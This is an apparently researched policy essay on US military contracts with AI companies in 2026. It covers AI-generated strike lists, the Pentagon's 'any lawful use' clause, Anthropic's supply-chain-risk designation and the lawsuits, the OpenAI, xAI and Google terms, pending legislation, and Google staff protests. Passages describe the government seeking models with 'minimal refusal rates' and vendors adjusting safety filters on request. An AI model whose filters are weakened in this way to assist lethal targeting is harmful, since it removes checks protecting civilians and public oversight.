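In the second case, Gemini reads drone reports and intercepted messages and proposes buildings to bomb. An officer sees each building's coordinates and a short reason for choosing it, and approves the target within a few seconds.

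This is close to what the military already does. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic's Claude was generating proposed targets in the Iran campaign. According to NOTUS, Claude helped with 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people were working at the same time, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on each target.

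Google could hardly have built such a system under its 2018 AI Principles, because a list of buildings to bomb directly facilitates injury, which the principle on weapons ruled out. If the Pentagon had built the list itself with a general version of Gemini, Google could have argued that the model's principal purpose was something else. The sentence on target selection reported to be in the 2026 deal would not rule out the system either, since the Pentagon could call the officer's approval "appropriate" oversight.

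The officer's approval also keeps the system out of senior review under Directive 3000.09. Software that brings possible targets to an operator's attention is semi-autonomous if the operator makes the selection. The Pentagon decides how to read its own directive, though a strict reader could object that an officer who approves everything in seconds isn't selecting anything. The Pentagon might even conclude that the software is not part of a weapon system, in which case the directive would not apply. CSIS suggests treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the definitions because people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

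The law of war is a stronger limit. Attackers must take feasible precautions to check that a target is military and to spare civilians. An officer who glances at a target for a few seconds may breach that duty if there is no immediate threat and there was time for a ten-minute check. The strike would then also fall outside Google's licence. But Google would not know, and the military would usually be the first to judge whether its own precautions were adequate.

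More time would help only if the officer used it to check the underlying information. US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran, reportedly because outdated data labelled the building a military facility. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require a review of at least five seconds, but an officer who looked at that label for five seconds would probably still have believed it.

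### Whether companies or public law should set the limits

Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, argues that elected officials should fill these gaps and companies should stay out. He agrees with Anthropic's red lines and calls the government's retaliation an abuse of power, but he objects that company leaders whom voters cannot remove would be deciding for almost 350 million Americans what their military may do. He adds that the next chief executive could drop the limits without telling anyone.

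His most original argument is that a contract that quietly restrains the Pentagon reduces the pressure on Congress to pass a lasting law, because nobody protests and no legislator holds a hearing. He thinks an illusion of protection is more dangerous than an obvious lack of it. By that reasoning, the sentence on surveillance and weapons in Google's amendment may be worse than no sentence at all, because it lets Google reassure the public but apparently doesn't bind the Pentagon.

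Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, also wants public law to set the limits, but she is more worried about what happens without it. She calls the present system "regulation by contract". Under an any-lawful-use clause, she writes, the government is "the first and often only interpreter in the moment". A company that disagrees can usually complain only afterward. Under a standard federal contract, the remedy is usually money, months or years later. An other transaction agreement guarantees no dispute process unless the parties wrote one in.

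A right to cancel would not necessarily help, because by the time a company uses it, the government has already done what the company objects to. Tillipman also cites a report that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. She thinks technical controls could do more than contract terms, since a filter can block a request before anyone acts on the answer. But Google reportedly agreed to help adjust its filters when the government asks.

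The administration wants to remove that kind of control from every vendor. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Trump went further in NSPM-11, which requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that national security staff depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. A vendor that requested a veto today would be asking the Pentagon to depart from presidential policy.

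Part of this rule is sound, because a commander should not have to worry that a company will switch off a system during an operation. But a company can agree never to do that and still refuse, before it signs, to sell its model for certain uses. *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, treats such refusals as ordinary commerce, since the Pentagon can buy from another company. Gantt's democratic argument doesn't rule them out either. It shows that Congress should be able to overrule a company's limits, but Congress has not voted to give the Pentagon every lawful use of every model.

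All of these writers call for legislation. Schneier and Sanders write that if the public finds AI surveillance or autonomous warfare unacceptable, "we need to pass new legal restrictions on those military activities". Tillipman wants answers from "Congress and the courts". Appealing to elected government is therefore a weak defence of the any-lawful-use clause while Congress leaves the main questions open and the executive branch answers them for itself.

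### What Congress did in 2026

When Google signed the classified amendment, Congress was "far from passing" rules for military AI, according to Axios, although Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, had proposed the AI Guardrails Act in March. The bill's supporters still wanted the military to use AI. The summary from her office, *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), begins by urging the Pentagon to adopt AI "at speed and at scale".

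Several more bills followed in June, mostly from Democrats. Their sponsors hoped to add them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill that Congress almost always passes. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The House draft would speed up the use of AI models and train staff to use them, but would not strengthen the requirements for human control of autonomous weapons, according to *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, a statement by Americans for Responsible Innovation.

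The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in the version it finished on 10 June. Its text largely follows a bill that the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons had introduced two days earlier, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The Arms Control Association describes the main provisions:

- The directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and its review process would become law, so the Pentagon could not drop them by itself.
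- Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control.
- The military would have to keep records of how a system selected its targets, and a database of failures and near misses.
- No one could use AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so its plan would regulate autonomous weapons rather than ban them. The committee gave much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds.

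The bill's provision on records would be the most useful for the strike list, because investigators could find out why the software proposed a building and, if the records included the time of approval, how long the officer took. But NOTUS notes that the bill does not define what human judgment would involve. Its requirements mostly concern what the machine must allow a person to do, so an officer with every control available could still approve each target after only a glance.

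The bill would do less about the location profiles. It would ban the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, restoring something like the Biden-era restriction in a more durable form. The ban could protect the protest group, unless the Pentagon argued that it was tracking foreign money rather than protest. The Arms Control Association found the bill less specific on domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills, and did not mention any rule on buying data.

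Some members of Congress doubt that any written rule can last. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that an AI policy can be outdated six months after Congress or the Pentagon writes it. That is a good reason to leave technical details to a directive, but a weaker one for leaving basic duties out of a statute. A requirement that a person make the decision to use force, for example, does not depend on the latest model.

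The House and Senate had not settled the matter by late October. On 22 October the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still urging Congress to include such rules in the NDAA. The Senate's provisions can become law this year only if they remain in the bill after negotiations with the House, whose committee did not adopt similar ones.

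Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, and they take control in January 2027. Any bill not passed by then lapses, but the new majority can reintroduce it and hold hearings on the classified contracts. That improves the chances of a law, especially as Senate Republicans on the committee have already accepted the Reed–Coons provisions. Trump could still veto a bill that gave companies or courts more power over military AI, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to reach the two-thirds majority required in each chamber to override him.

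## How four companies answered the same demand

In early 2026, when Congress had not settled the limits on military AI, the Pentagon asked its suppliers to give up the restrictions in their own contracts. It wanted Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four companies with prototype agreements from 2025, to accept a clause allowing any lawful use of their AI on its classified networks. Anthropic refused, while OpenAI, xAI and Google signed, apparently on different terms.

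### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

The Department of War (2026) put the demand in writing in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memorandum that Hegseth issued on 9 January. He told the under secretary for acquisition to write standard "any lawful use" language into "any" contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. He did not specify whether officials had to add the language to existing contracts or only to new ones. The deadline applied to officials, not the companies, and Google signed 72 days before it.

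Hegseth justified the clause by saying the military needed models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." In the same memorandum, he said he wanted the newest models in military hands within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means making a model reliably do what people intend. Company limits could slow the Pentagon down because its lawyers would have to negotiate them with each vendor.

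The America First Policy Institute, a conservative policy group that supported the Pentagon in court, makes a fuller argument for the clause in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It repeats the familiar point that accountable officials should decide about war, and adds that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. That is a weak reason to forbid written limits, since a vendor with only a contract term can complain or sue but cannot stop an operation.

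The Pentagon had made the same demand before the memorandum. In autumn 2025 it told Anthropic that Claude could go on GenAI.mil only if the company dropped all its usage restrictions and accepted "all lawful uses", according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit Anthropic later brought. Google launched Gemini on that portal in December, and it may well have received the same demand and accepted it then. That would fit the press reports that Google had agreed to "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work before April. Lin's ruling concerns only Anthropic, so this is an inference.

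### Anthropic

Anthropic was already doing classified work. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Its usage policy for the military was looser than the public one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The military policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic kept these two prohibitions but agreed to drop most of its other restrictions.

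Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the Pentagon's two promises. The government version of Claude recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the scoring software could not block anything. The two sides were therefore arguing about contract language, and the Pentagon could have broken either promise without Anthropic finding out.

Amodei explained the red lines in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, between December 2025 and March 2026. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address". He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

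The Pentagon objected most to a company veto. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting on 4 December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. If that is accurate, officials had a fair complaint, because no commander would want to call a vendor during an attack. But the military would have needed to call only about uses that the contract prohibited, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

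Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By an undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that it endangered national security, which would restrict military use of its products. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. As Lin later noted, the two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

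Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" grant the requested access. Trump responded at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, by ordering every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told all military contractors to end "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence.

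The formal designation followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that Anthropic had insisted on limits beyond the law, wanted an "approval role" in operations and had become hostile in the press. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, although Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. On 4 March, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," which makes it hard to believe that he saw the company as a saboteur.

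More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. In its lawsuit, Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The worst of that loss has not happened, because Lin suspended the measures on 26 March.

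### OpenAI

OpenAI signed a deal for classified work on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later called it "definitely rushed". He said he had obtained guarantees on surveillance and autonomous weapons, on which Hegseth had just refused to compromise. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* recounts that observers therefore suspected OpenAI's safeguards were weaker than Anthropic's, or worthless.

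OpenAI published the main clauses the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract allows use for "all lawful purposes" but bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This adds little to existing rules, since Directive 3000.09 lets senior officials approve weapons that choose their own targets. The original surveillance clause was also weak. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which a lawyer could read as permitting any monitoring with some constraint.

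After heavy criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added stronger language on 2 March. Under the new text, the system "shall not be intentionally used" to spy on Americans at home, including by deliberately tracking them with personal data bought from companies. This goes beyond existing law, which largely allows such purchases. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. The Intercept (2026) judged that the company's "muddled messaging" that week had only raised more questions.

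The addition has weak points. It begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which the Pentagon could cite to argue that lawful tracking is still allowed, and the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" mean it doesn't cover data on Americans that the military collects while looking for something else. OpenAI also claims that the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies even if they later change, but the published text only partly supports this. The testing requirement cites Directive 3000.09 by date, while the clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. This could matter soon, because Trump has ordered an update of the directive.

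OpenAI relies on more than contract language. It says it runs the models only in the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over its safety filters, involves security-cleared engineers and researchers in the work, and can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. That is probably true of a drone that loses its radio link, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send the coordinates to a weapon.

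The contract released to The Intercept confirms that OpenAI's engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section. OpenAI therefore has some written oversight arrangement, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company oversees the Pentagon or only helps the Pentagon oversee the software.

#### The "minimal refusal rates" draft

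A disputed version of the contract bears on OpenAI's claim to control its filters. It describes "OpenAI Mission Models", built for national security work, as having "minimal refusal rates". A separate document shows that OpenAI and the government agreed on an expanded version with the same number on 6 February, three weeks before the classified deal. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that the disputed version was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and days afterwards said it was not the final version.

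OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the phrase, but that the company rejected it and "has never agreed" to such language. The Pentagon says that the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. Because their accounts now agree, the denial is probably correct, but neither has released the final text of that version, and the matching passage in the 27 February contract is blacked out. By OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon asked in writing for models that rarely refuse. That makes it more likely that the Pentagon also wanted the reported term requiring Google to help adjust its filters on request.

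### xAI and Google

Very little is known about xAI's terms. The company accepted all lawful uses on classified networks before Google did. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was already planning in January to put xAI's Grok on classified and unclassified networks. The xAI documents released so far have no oversight section, but they do not include its classified contract. There is no public sign that xAI asked for limits, which is weak evidence that it did not.

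Google signed on 27 April, 59 days after OpenAI, so it had time to study OpenAI's published clauses and the public reaction to them. OpenAI says it also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. Nothing public shows that the Pentagon agreed. If it did, Google could have had OpenAI's surveillance clause of 2 March but accepted weaker wording.

| | Anthropic (terms it kept) | OpenAI | xAI | Google |
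|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Refused on 26 February; designated on 3 March | Signed on 27 February; revised on 2 March | Signed before Google | Signed on 27 April |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with bought data | Unknown | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Barred where existing rules require human control | Unknown | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
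| Do the limits bind? | Yes, by contract only | Surveillance: probably. Weapons: yes, but they add little | Unknown | Apparently not |
| Safety filters | Monitoring that could not block requests | OpenAI claims full control | Unknown | Google helps adjust them on request |
| Oversight by the company | No direct view of use | Cleared staff; oversight section blacked out | Unknown | None reported |
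| Public text | Limits described in court records | Main clauses; contract partly blacked out | None of the classified deal | A few leaked phrases |

Charlie Bullock, the LawAI researcher, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, both read Google's terms as weaker than OpenAI's. The published wording on surveillance supports this reading. In the hypothetical case of the protest group, OpenAI could cite a clause that uses "shall not" and explicitly mentions purchased data, while Google could cite only "should not".

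The gap is smaller on weapons. Neither contract would clearly stop an officer from approving a list of targets in seconds. Google's sentence covers more, because it mentions target selection and does not depend on an existing rule that requires human control, but it seems to be advice. OpenAI's clause adds little to what already bound the Pentagon. The comparison also favours OpenAI because OpenAI chose which clauses to publish, while Google's terms were leaked.

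### The court rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two procurement laws against it. One went to Lin's court in California and the other directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and the two courts reached opposite conclusions.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Anthropic showed, and the government did not dispute, that it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then argued instead that it feared Anthropic would "poison" a future version. Lin rejected this argument too, writing that national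 security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor, which both sides agreed it could do. She objected to the wider punishment, particularly Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic, for which she found no legal authority. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. About a week later, the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* reported that Michael had written on X that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk. He had a legal basis, because Lin's ruling did not cover the designation under the second law.

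The appeals court upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, were in the majority, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises their view that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's job.

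Their questions at the hearing in May suggest why they differed from Lin. Rao called an AI model "a fundamental black box", and Katsas worried that it "might not work in ways the government wants", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If unpredictability and distrust are enough, the Pentagon does not need to show that a company means harm. But every advanced model is hard to predict, as the government conceded in California, so the outcome would depend largely on whether the Pentagon distrusts the vendor. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, criticised the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening what counts as a risk and leaving contractors uncertain.

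On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of "hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). As of 20 November, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems, but Lin's ruling blocks the broader ban.

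### Whether fear of punishment explains Google's signature

The argument that Google was coerced begins with the timing. Google signed two months after the government had tried to cut a competitor off from every federal agency and military contractor. Lin had suspended most of those measures by then, but on 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the remaining designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military supply during a war. Google's lawyers could see that a company that refused might be shut out of Pentagon work for months, even if it eventually won in court.

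How much Google had to fear depends on why Anthropic was punished. Lin concluded that Anthropic was punished for its public criticism rather than its position in the negotiations. On her reading, Google could probably have turned down the classified work quietly and lost only the contract. But the government told her that it would have seen the same risk even if Anthropic had refused in silence. In their April order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the appeals judges also named the refusal as the impetus for the designation. If the government's account is true, any company that refused faced the same penalty, so the Pentagon's own defence in court is some of the best evidence that its suppliers were under pressure.

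But the four companies differed in other ways. Google is much larger than Anthropic and earns most of its money from advertising and other commercial business. It also sells cloud computing to the Pentagon and many of its contractors, so a ban like Hegseth's would have cost it more in absolute terms. Such a ban would also have disrupted those contractors, which made the threat harder to carry out. Anthropic had built its reputation on safety and told the court that giving up the red lines would "erode the very purpose" of the company. Google had removed its pledge on weapons in February 2025, eleven months before Hegseth's memorandum and a year before the ultimatum, so fear of a designation cannot explain that decision. Hegseth's remark that the other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, if true of Google, suggests that the company had not put up much resistance by late February.

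Refusing did not bring only losses. The government pointed out in court that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the designation. Lin answered, fairly, that her injunction had protected the company in the meantime, but investors did not treat the dispute as fatal.

Coercion also does not explain the difference between OpenAI's terms and Google's. OpenAI negotiated in a hurry while the government was punishing its rival, and still got firmer language than Google obtained after two months. Bargaining power may explain this better. On 27 February the Pentagon was about to lose Claude and needed a replacement. By late April it had OpenAI and xAI, so Google had less to bargain with. Google may also have asked for less.

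A company that quietly refused the clause would test Lin's reading, but none is known to have done so. The closest case is Google's withdrawal from the drone-swarm contest on 11 February. Google gave the Pentagon a bland reason, said nothing in public, and suffered no known penalty. Turning down one project is much easier for the Pentagon to accept than rejecting its standard terms, but the withdrawal shows that Google could still refuse some military work in the same month as the ultimatum.

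## What staff did and reported, 2024 to 2026

Employee protests in 2024 did not change Google's position on military work, and dozens of employees lost their jobs. On 16 April, staff held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and in Thomas Kurian's office in Sunnyvale, California, to demand that Google drop Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Police arrested nine people, and Google dismissed 28 employees the next day. No Tech for Apartheid, which organised the sit-ins, later put the total dismissed at about 50 and said that some were only bystanders. Google said it had confirmed that everyone it dismissed took part in the disruption. Google does not appear to have dismissed anyone for signing the Maven letter in 2018, though most employers would treat the occupation of an office more severely than a petition.

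Nearly 200 DeepMind staff, about 5 percent of the unit, signed a letter dated 16 May 2024. They asked managers to find out whether armed forces and weapons makers were using DeepMind's technology through Google Cloud, to cut off any that were, and to create a body that would keep military customers away in future. TIME reported on the letter that August, by which time the staff said they had received no meaningful response. In February 2025, Google deleted its pledge on weapons.

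### Turner's campaign inside DeepMind

The fullest inside account of 2026 comes from Alex Turner, the DeepMind research scientist who resigned over the classified amendment. His campaign began with immigration enforcement. After federal agents killed two people in January, Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to parts of the Department of Homeland Security. He emailed Pichai, Hassabis and Kurian in February to ask them to stop the sales, and none replied. When the Pentagon began to press Anthropic over its red lines, he turned to the deal Google was negotiating for Gemini.

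Turner doubted that another mass petition to management would work. He thought Google would accept losing 100 research engineers but not the few people it could hardly replace, and he settled on one of them, Jeff Dean. Dean was Google's chief scientist, co-led the Gemini project, and had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons. Turner preferred to rely on Dean alone because Pichai could break up a larger group by offering some members retention bonuses.

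On 26 February, Turner posted a message in DeepMind's discussion channel urging the industry to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He understood that Google disapproved of organising through large internal channels, so he wrote to them privately, and within a day or two about 250 DeepMind and research staff had signed a petition to Dean. They asked him to "do everything in your power" to stop any deal that crossed the red lines on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Many signers also opposed warrantless surveillance of people in other countries, according to a footnote reported by The New York Times, but they left this out to improve their chances. Turner now regrets the omission.

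Employees of Google and OpenAI also supported Anthropic in court. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, organised an amicus brief, in which outsiders advise a court on a case. AI professionals signed it in early March in their own names. Eighteen of them worked at DeepMind, and Turner says he recruited eight of those. Dean signed too, after Turner contacted him. Turner also sent Google's lawyers several memos suggesting that the company file its own brief. Google never filed one, though Microsoft did.

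Turner reports that throughout March, senior managers assured him Google would not accept an "all lawful use" deal. He wrote a memo arguing that it would, citing its many government contracts, its exposure to antitrust cases and its record of complying when less was at stake. The assurances were already hard to believe, because the press had reported that Google had accepted the same wording for unclassified work.

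### The 25-page proposal

Turner thought that if Dean confronted Pichai, Pichai might answer with vague promises, so Turner spent his holiday time drafting contract terms that Dean could ask for. He later published a version that any company could use, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. It sets two limits on AI sold to government bodies that can use force, detain people or investigate them.

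The first limit bars any system from using the company's AI to select and attack targets unless an identifiable person independently judges each attack. A system that proposes targets too quickly for anyone to evaluate them would break this limit, even if an officer formally approves each one. The limit would therefore rule out approving a list of strikes in seconds, which the reported wording of Google's amendment does not. The military could still use the AI for missile defence, logistics and research.

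The second limit stops an agency from using the AI to profile people from bulk data, including data bought from brokers, unless it already has specific grounds to investigate each person. For anyone in the United States, the agency would also need a judge's order, so the unit that wanted profiles of a protest group's members would have to go to court about each of them.

Turner also proposed a seven-member review body, with four members from the company's AI researchers, two from its government sales arm and one person with independent expertise. The chief scientist would appoint them. They would review any contract that might involve targeting or profiling before the company signed it, normally within ten business days. Other contracts could go ahead and be reviewed afterwards.

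The body could not block a contract. If the chief executive rejected a finding and a majority of members stood by it, a yearly transparency report to all AI staff would record the override. Management could change or dissolve the body only after giving staff 30 days' notice and disclosing any unresolved findings. Turner wanted to prevent Google from weakening the body as quietly as it had weakened the AI Principles.

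These terms required little of management, which would still make every decision. They relied heavily on employees, because executives would face consequences for an override only if staff reacted to it. Outsiders would learn of an override only through a leak, since the report was internal and legal privilege would cover the body's deliberations. Still, employees would have learned more from the report than they learned from Google in April 2026.

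The hardest terms for the Pentagon to accept would have been the rules on where the AI could run. Any use involving targeting or profiling had to take place in a cloud that Google could monitor and suspend. Air-gapped sites could receive only models from which Google had removed those abilities, which would have kept the general version of Gemini off isolated classified networks. This rule also assumes that developers can remove an ability permanently, although researchers have often restored abilities removed this way. Turner agrees that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, and says Google could then have walked away.

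#### How it lapsed

Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and proposed that Dean head the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April, Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Neither replied at first. After a reminder, one referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed excited by the proposal but said he would not hear back for months. Turner asked the senior staff to give Hassabis an assessment either way, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. They did not reply, and Google signed the classified amendment 26 days after Turner wrote to Hassabis.

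As far as Turner knows, nobody rejected the proposal. He allows that there may have been "some unknown but legitimate complication". The negotiators may have preferred the wording that Google had reportedly already proposed. An executive who wanted the deal also had little reason to hurry a review of terms that the Pentagon was bound to refuse.

### What others confirm, and what Turner infers about Dean

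The New York Times independently reported the petition to Dean, and Dean's signature on the brief is public. Turner is the only source for the managers' assurances, the lunch and the unanswered messages. He avoids quoting private conversations, and tells readers that they cannot verify his characterisations and should "weight them accordingly". *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary that draws on Turner's essay, notes that Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, reached a similar view of how the company's safeguards had failed. This supports Turner's judgement of the outcome but does not confirm what anyone told him in private.

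Turner's most serious criticism of Dean is an inference. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner writes that he is "comfortable guessing" that Dean never threatened to leave, because a threat would have produced at least some binding terms. This assumes a threat would have worked, but Dean could have made one and failed, or argued against the deal without threatening to resign. OpenAI got firmer wording on surveillance, but it probably had more bargaining power than Google. Dean did more in public than any other Google executive, but what he told Pichai in private is unknown.

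### The letter to Pichai

On 27 April, the day of the signing, employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified military work. In the text given to Bloomberg for *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), they wrote, "As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power," and added that the systems make mistakes. Their objection included lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance but extended beyond them, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal*. They also asked Google to disclose its current Pentagon contracts and to set up a permanent ethics board with employees on it, Quartz (2026) reported. DeepMind staff had asked for a similar body in 2024.

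Reported signature counts range from 560 to about 1,000, mainly because people kept signing. ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* counted more than 560, and IBTimes UK reported 600, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents who signed openly. Turner, who signed the letter, writes that more than 600 people did. The highest figure comes from one anonymous DeepMind researcher, who told Nolan in early May that the letter had around 1,000 signatures. It probably had about 600 when Pichai received it, and perhaps 1,000 a week later.

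The signers did not all want the same thing. Turner thought refusing every classified contract was the wrong limit, but better than no limit. Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who had complained that the company's assurances were too broad, was especially worried about AI agents that act with some independence. She told Bloomberg that Google was giving away a powerful tool and "giving up on any kind of control" over its use, as The Next Web reported.

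### The resignations

René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, resigned in June. According to People Matters, which quotes his letter, he called himself a pacifist and wrote that he had long ago decided not to contribute to offensive military activities. He hoped that management would rediscover "its moral compass". *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that he called his decision "unavoidable".

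Turner left on 9 June without another job. He objected to a contract that gave Google no way to refuse particular uses. Unlike Mayrhofer, he did not object to all military work, and his proposal would have let Google sell a lot to the Pentagon. He writes that he might have stayed a few more months if Google had not signed the contract.

Liguori stopped working at the end of April, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. Her first concern was Nimbus. When she returned from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her team about it, and a senior manager refused her request to discuss it at a meeting, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). She says moderators then deleted links she posted in internal channels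 to articles containing the word "genocide", under a policy against aggressive language.

Her resignation letter went beyond military contracts. She no longer believed that Google's technology would benefit society overall, and called the race to deploy AI agents "a terrible idea", according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). The Pentagon deal made her stop work, but she might well have left eventually without it.

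When Turner published his essay in July, he knew of only one other departure over the deal, Mayrhofer's. In October the BBC reported that more staff had left or were preparing to leave, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Google responded that it applies oversight to its public-sector work, although the reported terms of the classified amendment do not provide for any.

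Dean announced in August that he was leaving to co-found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific and engineering research. Turner welcomed the departure as consistent with the 2018 pledge, but acknowledges that nothing public connects it with the Pentagon deal. Dean retains ties to Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is a founding investor in the startup and will supply its computing power (Fortune, 2026).

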